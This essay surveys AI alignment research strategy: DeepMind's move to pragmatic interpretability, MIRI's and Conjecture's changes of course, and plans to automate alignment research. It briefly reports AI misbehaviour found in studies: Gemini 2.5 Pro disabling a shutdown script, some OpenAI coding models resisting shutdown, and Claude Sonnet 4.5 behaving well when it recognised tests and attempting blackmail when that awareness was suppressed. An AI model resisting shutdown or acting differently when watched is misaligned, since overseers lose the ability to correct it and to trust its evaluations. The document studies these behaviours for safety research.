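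The team moved its effort to other methods but kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring data and models. It said it might return to them if it found an important and tractable direction, or if others made significant progress on the main faults. It did not say how much progress would be enough.

### Giving up complete reverse-engineering

The second decision went further, because the evidence against autoencoders is evidence against one method. Complete reverse-engineering could still succeed by another.

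Google DeepMind gives several more reasons for doubting this approach. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so the experiment doesn't show what the disabled part was doing. Newer models also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which makes a full explanation of their behaviour much more complicated. The models have also become more interesting to study because they sometimes cheat, deceive or notice that someone is testing them, and researchers can work on these problems without explaining the whole network.

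The team thinks the next researcher to enter the field would do more good with the pragmatic approach, but it does not claim that full understanding is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. It wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it takes seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five years. It also says that short feedback loops would be worth having even if AGI were 20 years away, because long-term progress usually consists of shorter steps.

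### The new procedure

A focused project now begins with a real problem and proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Choose a goal that would help AGI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when people test them. The team calls this a "North Star".
2. Find a proxy task, which researchers can measure on today's models. It is a good proxy only if success would convince them that they had made progress towards the goal.
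3. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a linear probe. Develop something new only if these fail.
4. Keep checking whether the proxy still tracks the goal. For example, a lie detector might score perfectly by catching models that write "I should lie now" and miss every model that lies more carefully.

Researchers may also explore without a proxy task if they start from a realistic setting and agree on a time limit, for which the team aims for two weeks. At the end, they look for an objective test of what they think they have found, which can be as simple as predicting the effect of a change to the prompt. If they can't find one, they should move on or extend the project once, again with a fixed limit.

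This stopping rule is much more definite than anything in the companies' safety plans. Under it, Wentworth and Lorell would probably have had to stop work on their image editor after about a month instead of three or four. However, the rule applies to individual projects, and the team allows people to try one approach after another to the same hard problem. The team also accepts that some research, such as designing new types of network, needs longer limits.

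An investigation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the third step. While solving mathematics problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished, which looked like a desire for self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need a more elaborate method. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even after this clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

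### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one, it took the most ethical action.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector. To make one, researchers can give a model two prompts that differ in one respect, for instance one that suggests a test and one that suggests real use, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. The difference, v, roughly represents the idea of being in a test. They then subtract αv from the model's activations as it runs, where α controls the strength of the change. When the team partly suppressed Sonnet 4.5's awareness of the test, the model misbehaved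 in about 8% of cases.

The model's true rate of misbehaviour could be higher than 8%, because the suppression was incomplete, or lower, if the vector also contained ideas connected with misbehaviour and so caused some of it. Google DeepMind thinks the second possibility unlikely here but says researchers must check for it. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to attempt blackmail, so the result depends on the choice of vector. Still, the experiment gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0%.

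It also supports the advice to start with simple methods. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one, although the DeepMind team would have expected them to help with such an abstract idea.

But Lindsey's team did not follow the rest of the procedure. They began because they were curious what would happen if the model thought it was in real use. In another project, members of the team spent a month or two asking what a chatbot's "assistant" character consists of, without a clear goal, before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it. They turned this into measurable tasks only afterwards. Google DeepMind admits that the project might have gone nowhere if they had looked for proxy tasks from the start. It attributes the success to the team's early access to new models and unusually good judgement, and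 advises most other researchers to keep to the limits. This advice is hard to apply because people with poor judgement about research seldom know they have it.

### The case for full understanding

Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking only for himself. He compares pragmatic work to debugging a program by having it print a few messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A proper debugger, which shows the program's internal state, often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Understanding should also stay useful for longer, because developers who know why a safety technique works have some idea of which changes would break it. This matters a great deal if future AI is very different from today's.

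He also thinks the field is advancing. Researchers in this tradition look for a "circuit", the part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit used over 1,500 channels for one simple behaviour, and the explanation left out another major part of the network. Gao and his colleagues train models with sparse connections, and can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. To check a circuit, they replace everything outside it with its average value over the training text and test whether the model still produces the behaviour.

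This is a large improvement, but the comparison is not quite fair because the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model, whereas Gao's team built new models to be easy to explain. Gao guesses that the method can be extended to existing models, but accepts that it cannot itself scale to the most advanced ones. His next milestone is a fully interpretable model comparable to GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. He hopes its structure would help researchers explain the next model.

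Gao agrees that a field needs feedback, and proposes to test the explanations themselves. In a strict test, researchers would replace the model's activations with what their explanation predicts and see whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests he knows of, so researchers have to use weaker tests. Gao takes this to mean that the field has good measures on which its methods have plenty of room to improve, but a sceptic could just as reasonably conclude that nobody is close to an adequate explanation.

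These tests are better than reconstruction error in that a perfect score would be strong evidence of understanding. But a partial score has the same problem as reconstruction error. If an explanation accounts for 60% of a model's performance, nobody can say whether the remaining 40% includes the behaviour that matters for safety.

One commenter argued that no person could ever keep every detail of a large model in mind, and that a more modest aim would hardly differ from pragmatic interpretability. They still wanted the research to continue. Another commenter defended the research by arguing that pragmatic methods can only achieve so much. In their view, developers who train a model against a detector of bad behaviour also encourage bad behaviour that the detector misses, while a full explanation might let them correct the cause. This commenter would call a line of research promising if it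 could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

### Discoveries nobody can foresee

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo made a more general objection in a comment on the DeepMind post. He thinks researchers who ask how their work will have an impact, especially within ten years, steer themselves away from the most important discoveries. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what a theory of mechanics would do for the world, especially before he had the theory.

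Rohin Shah, lead author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, replied that the "vast, vast majority of progress" comes from incremental work. Another commenter agreed. They did not expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought incremental work could greatly reduce the risk.

Both claims can be true, since a few unforeseeable discoveries might matter enormously even if most progress is incremental. Ngo and Shah turned out to disagree about what alignment needs. Ngo wants research that could explain something fundamental about intelligence and, if it succeeded, would let people know in advance that a system was safe. He thinks that engineering may also reduce the risk, but only with luck, and that it can easily do harm. Shah thinks engineering substantially reduces the risk on average, even if nobody can be sure beforehand that it has worked.

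David Bau, who leads an academic interpretability laboratory, defended curiosity with a historical example at a workshop that month. In *In Defense of Curiosity*, Bau (2025) recounts that Venetian glassmakers around 1600 were making spectacles, a practical and very valuable product. In 1609 Galileo built a telescope from the same kind of glass and showed the senate how to spot ships far out at sea. Then he pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and found moons around Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would bear on them. Bau agreed and revised the text.

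The revised story supports Ngo's view that researchers need not foresee a practical use, but it is less of an argument against time limits. Galileo would have met a two-week deadline, since he worked out that the points of light near Jupiter were moons within about a week of first seeing them. Newton, however, would not have finished his theory of gravity in two weeks.

The Google DeepMind team concedes that aggressive time limits may mean missing some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. But the team thinks too many interpretability researchers already do undirected research, because they enjoy it. It bases this on its impression of the field and admits the numbers are hard to judge.

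### When the score becomes the aim

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that the pragmatic approach combines the disadvantages of two others. Its researchers take on the extra work of studying a model's internals, but must compete on a practical score with people who skip that work. Projects survive if they improve the score, whether or not they explain anything. Yogesh fears that a better score will eventually become the only recognised form of progress.

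Google DeepMind had partly anticipated this, since a proxy task can itself be a test of understanding. But even a task that seems a fair test of whether people can discover a model's goal can be passed without explaining anything inside the model. In one study, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to discover it. The colleagues also had the training data, a small part of which was obviously suspicious, and some of them succeeded with little more than a clever text search.

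Yogesh's own example is a newer method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model may report structure that isn't there. The method could help researchers find things to investigate, but it is poor evidence that the pragmatic approach leads to understanding. It doesn't support Gao's case either, because the description is not a circuit that anyone can check step by step.

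Jacob Steinhardt proposes a middle position. He thinks pragmatic researchers give too little attention to how networks build complex computations from simpler ones, and that the ambitious approach is indirect and perhaps impossible. He would train an AI assistant on a task it can do well only by learning about another model's internal structure, such as predicting what the model will do when researchers alter its activations. In the version he and his colleagues built, one part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a second part must answer people's questions from that list alone. An assistant trained this way may understand far more than any person could, and people can check many of its answers by experiment.

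This gives researchers a score that should improve with more data and computing power and is harder to raise without learning something about the model. Yogesh's worry still applies to the most important questions. A claim that the model is secretly planning something is much harder to test than a prediction about what it will do after a change to its activations.

### What would make each side stop

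None of the participants has stated a full stopping rule for their own approach. Their measures of progress suggest what one might look like.

| Position | Evidence of progress | Result that should count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Simple methods succeed on proxy tasks | Methods that succeed on today's models repeatedly fail on the next generation |
| Gao | Explanations pass stricter tests | Strict scores stay at zero, or sparse circuits never carry over to ordinary models |
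| Ngo | A discovery about intelligence in general | Hard to specify, since he doubts that anyone can foresee how a discovery will matter |
| Steinhardt | Assistants predict the effects of changes to a model | Predictions stop improving with more data, or people can't use the answers |

The last column is an inference from what each of them values, and no row includes a date. Gao says that full understanding might not be possible, but sets no deadline for the interpretable GPT-1. Google DeepMind gives a project two weeks but sets no time limit for its own new approach.

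A commenter on the DeepMind post had already left interpretability out of a list of open problems in AI safety. The commenter thought the disappointing outcome was entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's excessive admiration for its leading figures. The commenter may have been right about complete reverse-engineering. But the years of work on it trained people to work with a model's internals, and Google DeepMind credits that skill for the audit of Sonnet 4.5. It is uncertain how much of that work the audit required, since the successful vector needed only two prompts.

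The hidden-goal test could be changed so that both Gao and the DeepMind team would have reason to accept it. The organisers would withhold the training data, so that a text search could not reveal the goal, and give one group every simple method and another the best available circuits. If the group with circuits kept losing as models became larger and better at hiding their goals, Gao would have a reason to reconsider that doesn't depend on how elegant the circuits are. If that group began to win, the DeepMind team would have the kind of evidence it says would bring it back to more complex methods.

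## Two organisations that changed course: MIRI and Conjecture

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers worked for a large company, which kept employing them after they changed their approach. A small independent organisation takes a bigger risk when it changes its approach, because its staff and donors may have chosen it for the one it wants to drop. MIRI and Conjecture, a London start-up, have both changed course and published their reasons. MIRI worked on the mathematical theory of agents for about ten years. Conjecture started with several lines of research and settled on one within two years.

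### MIRI's commitment to theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. At first they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive in 2023, recounts in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that Yudkowsky then looked into this assumption and decided he had been completely wrong. By about 2003 MIRI was working on alignment instead. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and clear thinking, and in 2013 it turned to mathematical research. MIRI therefore committed to alignment as a problem about ten years before it committed to a particular approach.

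MIRI published its first research agenda, on "agent foundations", in 2014. MIRI wanted mathematics that could describe a real AI system, which is part of the world it acts on. Textbook theory often places the agent outside that world, like a person playing a video game. A real system is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold a complete model of everything around it. It also has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against one another.

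Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, called the purpose of this research "deconfusion", meaning to enable people to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but need not confuse an ordinary student today, because later mathematicians worked out better concepts. MIRI's own example was logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Engineers had no use for the theory, and Soares did not expect them to. He valued it because nobody could have written one down a few years earlier.

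Outsiders have trouble judging progress of this kind. Soares conceded that people had to infer it mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He said MIRI had long-term models of which short-term results would indicate progress, but he did not list those results.

### The second research line

In 2017 MIRI began a second programme alongside agent foundations. It looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a model's numbers a little at a time in whatever direction improves its score. MIRI wanted a foundation for powerful AI that people could understand and align from the start, and its staff wrote software to test their intuitions about it. Agent foundations needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but MIRI thought good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new programme.

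In November 2018, Soares was optimistic about the research. He reported that nobody involved expected it to fail soon, and that some hoped it would eventually give them a way to attack every basic problem on their list.

He also announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results to itself. He worried mainly that a better understanding of alignment might help other people build more capable AI, and that nobody could tell in advance which results would do this. He gave interval arithmetic as an example of a result that would be safe to publish, because it tracks rounding errors and does nothing to speed up a calculation. His contrasting example was probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI's researchers had also found that they thought more freely in closed meetings, where they did not have to worry about the consequences of each idea.

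Soares expected this policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, donors would find it harder to judge the work, and outside researchers could offer less criticism. He thought MIRI could accept them because its finances had improved and it no longer saw outreach as its strength. He wrote that most people worried about advanced AI were already trying to influence others, and that MIRI's time was better spent on research.

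In December 2019 MIRI was still reporting steady progress, though it was disappointed with its concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) included a statement by Soares that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep putting their main efforts there. This was nearly four years after the programme began and two years after Soares's optimistic report.

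Soares explained that the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was. No single experiment had led to the decision. He did not know whether progress was slow because MIRI had carried out the project badly, the subject was very difficult or the underlying theory was wrong.

Another team should try MIRI's idea again if it was sound but badly carried out, and not if the theory was wrong. Because MIRI had not published the technical details, outsiders had little chance of telling which was the case, and they could not learn which particular ideas had failed. A failed programme can still be useful if it saves the next group four years, but MIRI lost much of that benefit by keeping its work secret. Secrecy may still have been the right policy if the ideas were dangerous, but outsiders cannot check whether they were.

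The timing of the decision may have been partly luck. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many of MIRI's researchers moved out of Berkeley to live and work together in the countryside. MIRI said they had started to get feedback sooner, run more experiments on the questions that divided them and change direction more often, and it described leaving the 2017 programme as the biggest of these changes. Without the move, the same staff might have continued the programme for another year with the same evidence.

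MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, including the cost of relocating people. Some people who had worked on the programme left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Others tried to rescue it or began different experiments. The older research on agents continued, and MIRI considered two parts of that research its most interesting published work of the year. One was Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", which treat the boundary between an agent and its environment as something to derive rather than assume. The other was Vanessa Kosoy's "infra-Bayesianism", a way to model reasoning when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner has considered.

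MIRI had no replacement ready for the programme it was leaving. Its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) told supporters that MIRI was looking for approaches with better odds, and that it might support a portfolio of different projects or explore for a while before committing to something entirely new. MIRI skipped its usual winter fundraiser because it wanted to wait until its plans were more solid.

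### From research to policy

MIRI searched through 2021 and 2022 but found no research programme that its leaders wanted to put first. In 2023 they decided to prioritise policy and public communication. They wanted governments to agree to stop the development of smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. This reversed what Soares had written about outreach five years earlier.

Bourgon gives two reasons. The first is that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. Bourgon's evidence for the second reason is more specific than anything MIRI published about the failure of the 2017 programme.

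The second reason is that the public was more receptive than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The majority leader opened a forum in the US Senate by asking Bourgon and the other guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

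These are good reasons to think that people would listen, but much weaker evidence that governments would agree to a halt, and Bourgon did not claim otherwise. He thought such efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan MIRI knew of. The decision therefore depended on comparing two small chances, with little data for either.

One member of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the update, arguing that research was the organisation's greater strength in the medium and long term. This member would have hired more people for experimental work and used technical results to support safety standards. They also expected more from persuading scientists and AI companies than from campaigning for new laws in the next one to three years.

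Readers of the update were mostly pleased, but one predicted that MIRI would not gain political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research. Another asked whether employees probably hired for their technical knowledge could do work that needed quite different skills.

### What happened to MIRI's theorists

MIRI mostly answered the question about skills by changing who worked there. As late as January 2024, Bourgon wrote that MIRI was continuing its alignment research and expanding the research team. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that MIRI was supporting various technical programmes, although policy and communication came first. Two months later, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would be "parting ways" with MIRI at the end of June and that the team's members would continue as independent researchers.

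Abram Demski, who was on the team, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. By August he had been without a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding. Much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone into the discussions that led to the decision, and later into applying for grants and jobs. So the theorists were losing research time well before they lost their jobs. That loss would not show up in a count of departures or in most publication-based measures of a pivot.

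The new work also started slowly. A member of MIRI's communications staff said in a forum reply that the effort of changing course was a large part of why 2024 had looked quieter from outside than 2023. By then MIRI had a new technical governance team and was doing much less alignment research. The communications team later reported that it had missed its planned launch dates for 2024, though it had eventually put up a new website with a plain explanation of the problem. It also said that demand for media interviews had fallen somewhat since 2023, when journalists had wanted more interviews with Yudkowsky and his colleagues than MIRI could give. MIRI had changed course partly because of that public interest, and some of it had faded while the new staff were still getting started.

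Some potential donors remained unconvinced. In the comments under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one of them argued that other organisations had also changed strategy after a failure and still had to explain to funders why they deserved support. The commenter asked MIRI for equally concrete answers. A MIRI employee replied, but said the reply was a personal opinion, not MIRI's position.

### Conjecture's first eight months

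Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in March 2022 with five employees. Many of the eight came from EleutherAI, an online group that built and released large language models. In its founding announcement, Conjecture (2022) said that it was a for-profit company because investors could help it grow quickly, and that the founders kept complete control.

Conjecture planned to work on several things at once. One group studied language models as "simulators", systems that can imitate many characters and have no fixed goals. Another worked on interpretability methods that would still be usable on very large models. A third studied the history and philosophy of alignment research, partly to find ideas that people had abandoned too soon. The company also ran Refine, a programme for new independent researchers. It hoped to give researchers enough security to develop their ideas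 over several years.

Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) concludes that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. The interpretability team had proposed dividing a network's activity into geometric regions called polytopes instead of looking at single neurons. A polytope tended to correspond to fewer unrelated things than a neuron did, but nobody could yet use this to do anything new. The essay on simulators was popular, but experienced researchers said it did not help them. Conjecture thought it had put too much effort into polishing these projects, each of which took months, and that shorter ones would have taught it more.

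Fundraising made this worse. The company spent a few months making its research easy for alignment funders to understand, and found that this slowed the research and raised less money than it had hoped. Senior staff also spent far more time with these funders than they had planned. Conjecture concluded that it should have built products and approached ordinary investors earlier.

Conjecture made four main changes. Its teams would work in much shorter cycles and publish results sooner, even if some turned out to be stupid. A separate product arm would begin testing demonstrations with users. Finally, the company would concentrate on one unifying agenda. It still believed that a larger portfolio gave a better chance of solving alignment, but did not think it had enough money to support one.

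In its retrospective, Conjecture looked for results that would make people say "woah, that really works", a standard too strict to help with choosing between approaches. Almost no line of alignment research would produce such a result in eight months, so finding none was very little evidence against any of the approaches. The complaints about polish and fundraising are more useful, because they concern habits the company could change whatever it worked on. Conjecture also had some early evidence that the change helped, since it thought its interpretability team had learned more in the latest two months than in the first six. But this was the company's own impression, and the team may have learned faster because it already had six months of experience.

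Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) also posted the retrospective on the Alignment Forum, where other researchers commented on it. Alex Flint pointed out that past progress in alignment seemed to have come from people who stared at a problem for a long time, and asked how Conjecture chose what to do in a two-week sprint. Neel Nanda strongly supported the plan to publish short experiments. Ben Pace praised the company's honesty about its results but worried about the products, because he thought making a clear profit might take three to five years of concentrated effort, during which Conjecture could lose its focus on alignment.

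### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture chose Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm, as its agenda and presented it in February 2023. Leahy (2024), in *2 Years*, describes it as a way to build general-purpose AI that works through a task in steps resembling human thought. Developers would first break tasks into basic operations, then combine language models with ordinary software to perform each operation reliably, and build up larger tasks from those parts.

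For example, suppose a company wants to check its invoices. A language model could read the total on each invoice, and ordinary software could find the matching order, subtract one figure from the other and flag any large difference. A person could test each step separately. If a single language model did the whole job, it might give the right answer most of the time without anyone knowing how.

The steps have to be extremely reliable. If each one succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 100-step task succeeds only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.99% per step, it succeeds about 99% of the time. Leahy claimed that the building blocks would have perfect accuracy, and that a CoEm system able to do a task once could do it any number of times. He gave no test results, and he was also inviting businesses to become customers. Even if every step passed its test, the invoice system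 could carry out a bad plan and pay the wrong suppliers.

Leahy presented CoEm as a solution to control, by which he meant knowing what a system can do and having it do exactly what people tell it. He thought this was much easier than making a system want what people want, and said nobody had solved that problem yet.

The approach also depended on politics. Alexandre, who interned at Conjecture in the summer of 2023, wrote an account of its strategy, and members of the company commented on it before he posted it. In his version, CoEm makes sense together with a campaign for strict international control of AI development. A reader asked what would happen if most companies adopted CoEm but a few kept building less transparent and more powerful systems. Alexandre replied that the agenda assumed enough international enforcement to stop them. If so, a technical success by Conjecture would not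 be enough unless governments also acted. Another reader wanted the company to test its pessimism about ordinary alignment methods before relying on it so heavily.

### The critics and the people who left

Conjecture lost researchers by changing its agenda. Two anonymous critics wrote in 2023 that many of its interpretability researchers had left after the turn to CoEm, and that the two people behind the essay on simulators had left in late 2022. One of those who left was the lead author of some early work on sparse autoencoders, the method that Google DeepMind stopped prioritizing in 2025. In 2024 it would have seemed that Conjecture had dropped a promising method just before it became popular, but a year later it seemed to have avoided a lot of disappointing work.

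The critics thought Conjecture had hired too quickly. It had grown to at least 22 people and raised about $10 million before it had a research result that they found promising. They argued that a larger team would make later changes harder, because managers would have more to coordinate and people would defend their own projects. Conjecture counted polishing its writing too much among its mistakes, but the critics found many of its posts hard to understand and evaluate. Both could be right if the company had spent its time on presentation without making its assumptions and evidence clearer.

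They were also doubtful about CoEm, which seemed to them extremely ambitious for a company of Conjecture's size. They said it was hard to judge because Conjecture was withholding many details, for reasons much like MIRI's.

Conjecture's executives answered that the critique was hostile and one-sided, and attacked strategies they had already dropped. They agreed that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so in public. They were willing to debate the new strategy, but refused to answer the piece line by line unless the critics rewrote it. One commenter defended the company by arguing that a group that makes many risky attempts will have little to show until one works, so people should judge how it chooses and drops projects. The critics replied that $10 million and twenty people were a lot to support without results.

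By February 2024 Conjecture had about twenty staff and its first business customers. Leahy wrote that most of what the company had tried had not worked, and that after "many months of dead ends" it was now "all in" on CoEm. The first ideas for CoEm dated from late summer 2022, before the retrospective, so the company took about a year and a half to commit to it fully. In December 2024 Conjecture published a plan for what it called Cognitive Software. In March 2026 that plan was still first in the list of latest articles on the company's website, so outsiders had little evidence of how the approach had fared since.

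### The two histories compared

| | MIRI, leaving the 2017 programme | MIRI, turning to policy | Conjecture, adopting CoEm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Progress too slow for the expected deadline | Less hope for technical work; a more receptive public | Weak results after eight months; shortage of money |
| Who decided | Mainly Soares and Yudkowsky | MIRI's leaders, with one published dissent | Apparently the founders, who controlled the company |
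| Carried over | Agent foundations; some attempts to rescue the programme | The belief that alignment is very hard; at first, the theory team | Engineering tools, shorter cycles, an interest in how language models work |
| Published stopping rule | None | None | None |
| Time taken | Nearly four years | Two to three years after the previous change | About a year and a half from first ideas to full commitment |

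Two histories can't show whether it is better to commit early or to explore first, especially when most of the evidence comes from people explaining decisions they had already made, often to donors or customers. The organisations also differed in age, income and legal form. Nobody knows what the 2017 programme would have achieved by 2024, or what Conjecture's interpretability team would have found if it had stayed together. The labels "committed" and "exploratory" also fit the two organisations badly. MIRI, the committed organisation, changed its main activity repeatedly. Conjecture, which began by exploring, settled on one approach and described it more confidently than MIRI described its own plans.

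Money and the deadline mattered in all three decisions at least as much as any finding about the approach. That is reasonable, but other researchers should be careful about treating these changes of course as judgments on the approaches. MIRI stopped funding its theorists because it expected too little time for their work to produce results. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 could accept everything else MIRI said and still fund them.

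In each organisation, a few people also made the decision largely by their own judgement. This let Conjecture move quickly, but left the researchers who disagreed with little choice but to leave. MIRI consulted its theorists for longer, and Demski lost months of research to the process. A rule agreed at the start might have reduced both problems, because staff would have known what result their jobs depended on and when to expect a decision.

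MIRI could have set such a rule in 2018 without revealing any dangerous ideas. Soares said he knew what sort of short-term results would count as progress. He could have given two or three trusted outsiders a sealed list of those results, with dates, and asked them to announce only how many MIRI had achieved. Conjecture could have set a rule more easily, because the central claim for CoEm is about reliability. In 2024 it could have published a set of hundred-step tasks and the failure rate at which it would give up the approach, then let its customers count the failures.

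## Leaving research to future AI systems

MIRI responded to a shortage of time by turning from research to policy. Another response is to build AI systems that can do alignment research and let them do most of it. They could work much faster than people, and many copies could run at once.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, sketch a typical version of the plan before criticising it:

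1. Build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and confirm that they are not "scheming", which means covertly pursuing a hidden aim.
2. Have these agents and human researchers work out how to align the next generation of agents, and estimate the probability that it is scheming.
3. If the risk is low and the estimate reliable, deploy the new generation and let it help to assess the one after that.
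4. Hand over the main responsibility for research once the agents outperform people at every relevant task.

In the early stages, people set the direction of research. Later, AI agents propose approaches and ways of measuring progress, while people judge the results and allocate resources, much as a funding body does.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. In one, people do all the work themselves. In the other, they first build an AI as good at alignment research as the best human experts. Such an AI should be no harder to align than a superintelligence, so if people could succeed by the first route, they could also succeed by the second, and probably faster. The second route might also work when the problem is too hard for people alone.

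### Flexible about methods, committed to a forecast

Researchers who follow this plan don't have to choose between theory and interpretability, because AI agents can try both and drop whichever fails. But the plan works only if AI becomes good enough at alignment research, people can tell whether to trust it, and enough time then remains to use it. If, for illustration, these conditions have probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%, each assuming the ones before, the plan has about a 34% chance of working. If any condition fails, researchers will have no alternative unless people have kept other research going.

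Carlsmith is fairly confident that AI systems will be capable of doing alignment research. He argues that an AI able to escape human control could probably also do this research at an expert level, since it would eventually have to align its own successors. That suggests a capable system will exist before a disaster, though perhaps only a few weeks before. He considers a shortage of time or resources a very serious risk to the plan, and says the only remedy is to do the work and make the time, including by slowing the development of more capable AI.

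### What waiting costs

Suppose a task would take a researcher four years at today's speed, and tools that arrive in two years will double the speed of research. If she starts now, she does half the task before the tools arrive and the other half in one more year, so she finishes after three years of work. If she waits for the tools, she finishes at the end of year 4 but works for only two years.

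Waiting saves a year of labour but delays the result by a year, so it is better only if she has a better use for the labour and nobody needs the result before the end of year 4.

Even then, waiting may not save her any time. Over the four years she can do as much as six years of work at today's speed, two before the tools arrive and four afterwards. The task takes up four of those six, which leaves two for other work. She can do that other work in the fourth year at double speed if she starts the task now, or in the first two years at normal speed if she waits, so she gets the same amount done either way.

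Waiting helps only if the tools speed up the task more than the other work. If they don't speed up the other work at all, she gets two years' worth of it done by waiting and only one year's worth by starting the task now. She should therefore begin with the work that future tools will speed up least. A funder can reason similarly about other people's labour. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, for example, decided to stop funding work that AI companies might do anyway.

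More powerful tools strengthen the case for waiting. If they made research ten times as fast, she would finish after 2.2 years by starting now and after 2.4 by waiting, so two years of early work would bring the result forward by about ten weeks. But tools can arrive late. If the tools that double her speed come two years late and she waits for them, she finishes at the end of year 6, although she could have finished at the end of year 4 without any tools. She can limit this delay by setting a date on which she will start whether or not the tools have arrived.

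### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set out a plan of this kind. A new team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

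The team planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate work they could not judge alone. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal structure, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected them. OpenAI had fixed the goal, the date and the budget but left the methods open, and it expected these priorities to "evolve substantially".

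The team lasted less than eleven months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then reassigned the remaining staff of about 25. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research.

The team's computing budget had fallen short before that. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to 20% and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. According to one of them, nobody had clearly defined whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

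The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. The team's closure is poor evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, because the team had neither the systems nor the computing power it needed. The closure does show that the plan depends on a company's willingness to pay for it. An automated workforce runs on computing power, so the people who allocate that power decide how much alignment research gets done. Product teams always compete for the same computing power.

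### What OpenAI has now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern" by its own measurements. The term means a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in its research organisation.

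That figure measures the agents' activity, not how much they achieved. Even among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a tiny share of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities.

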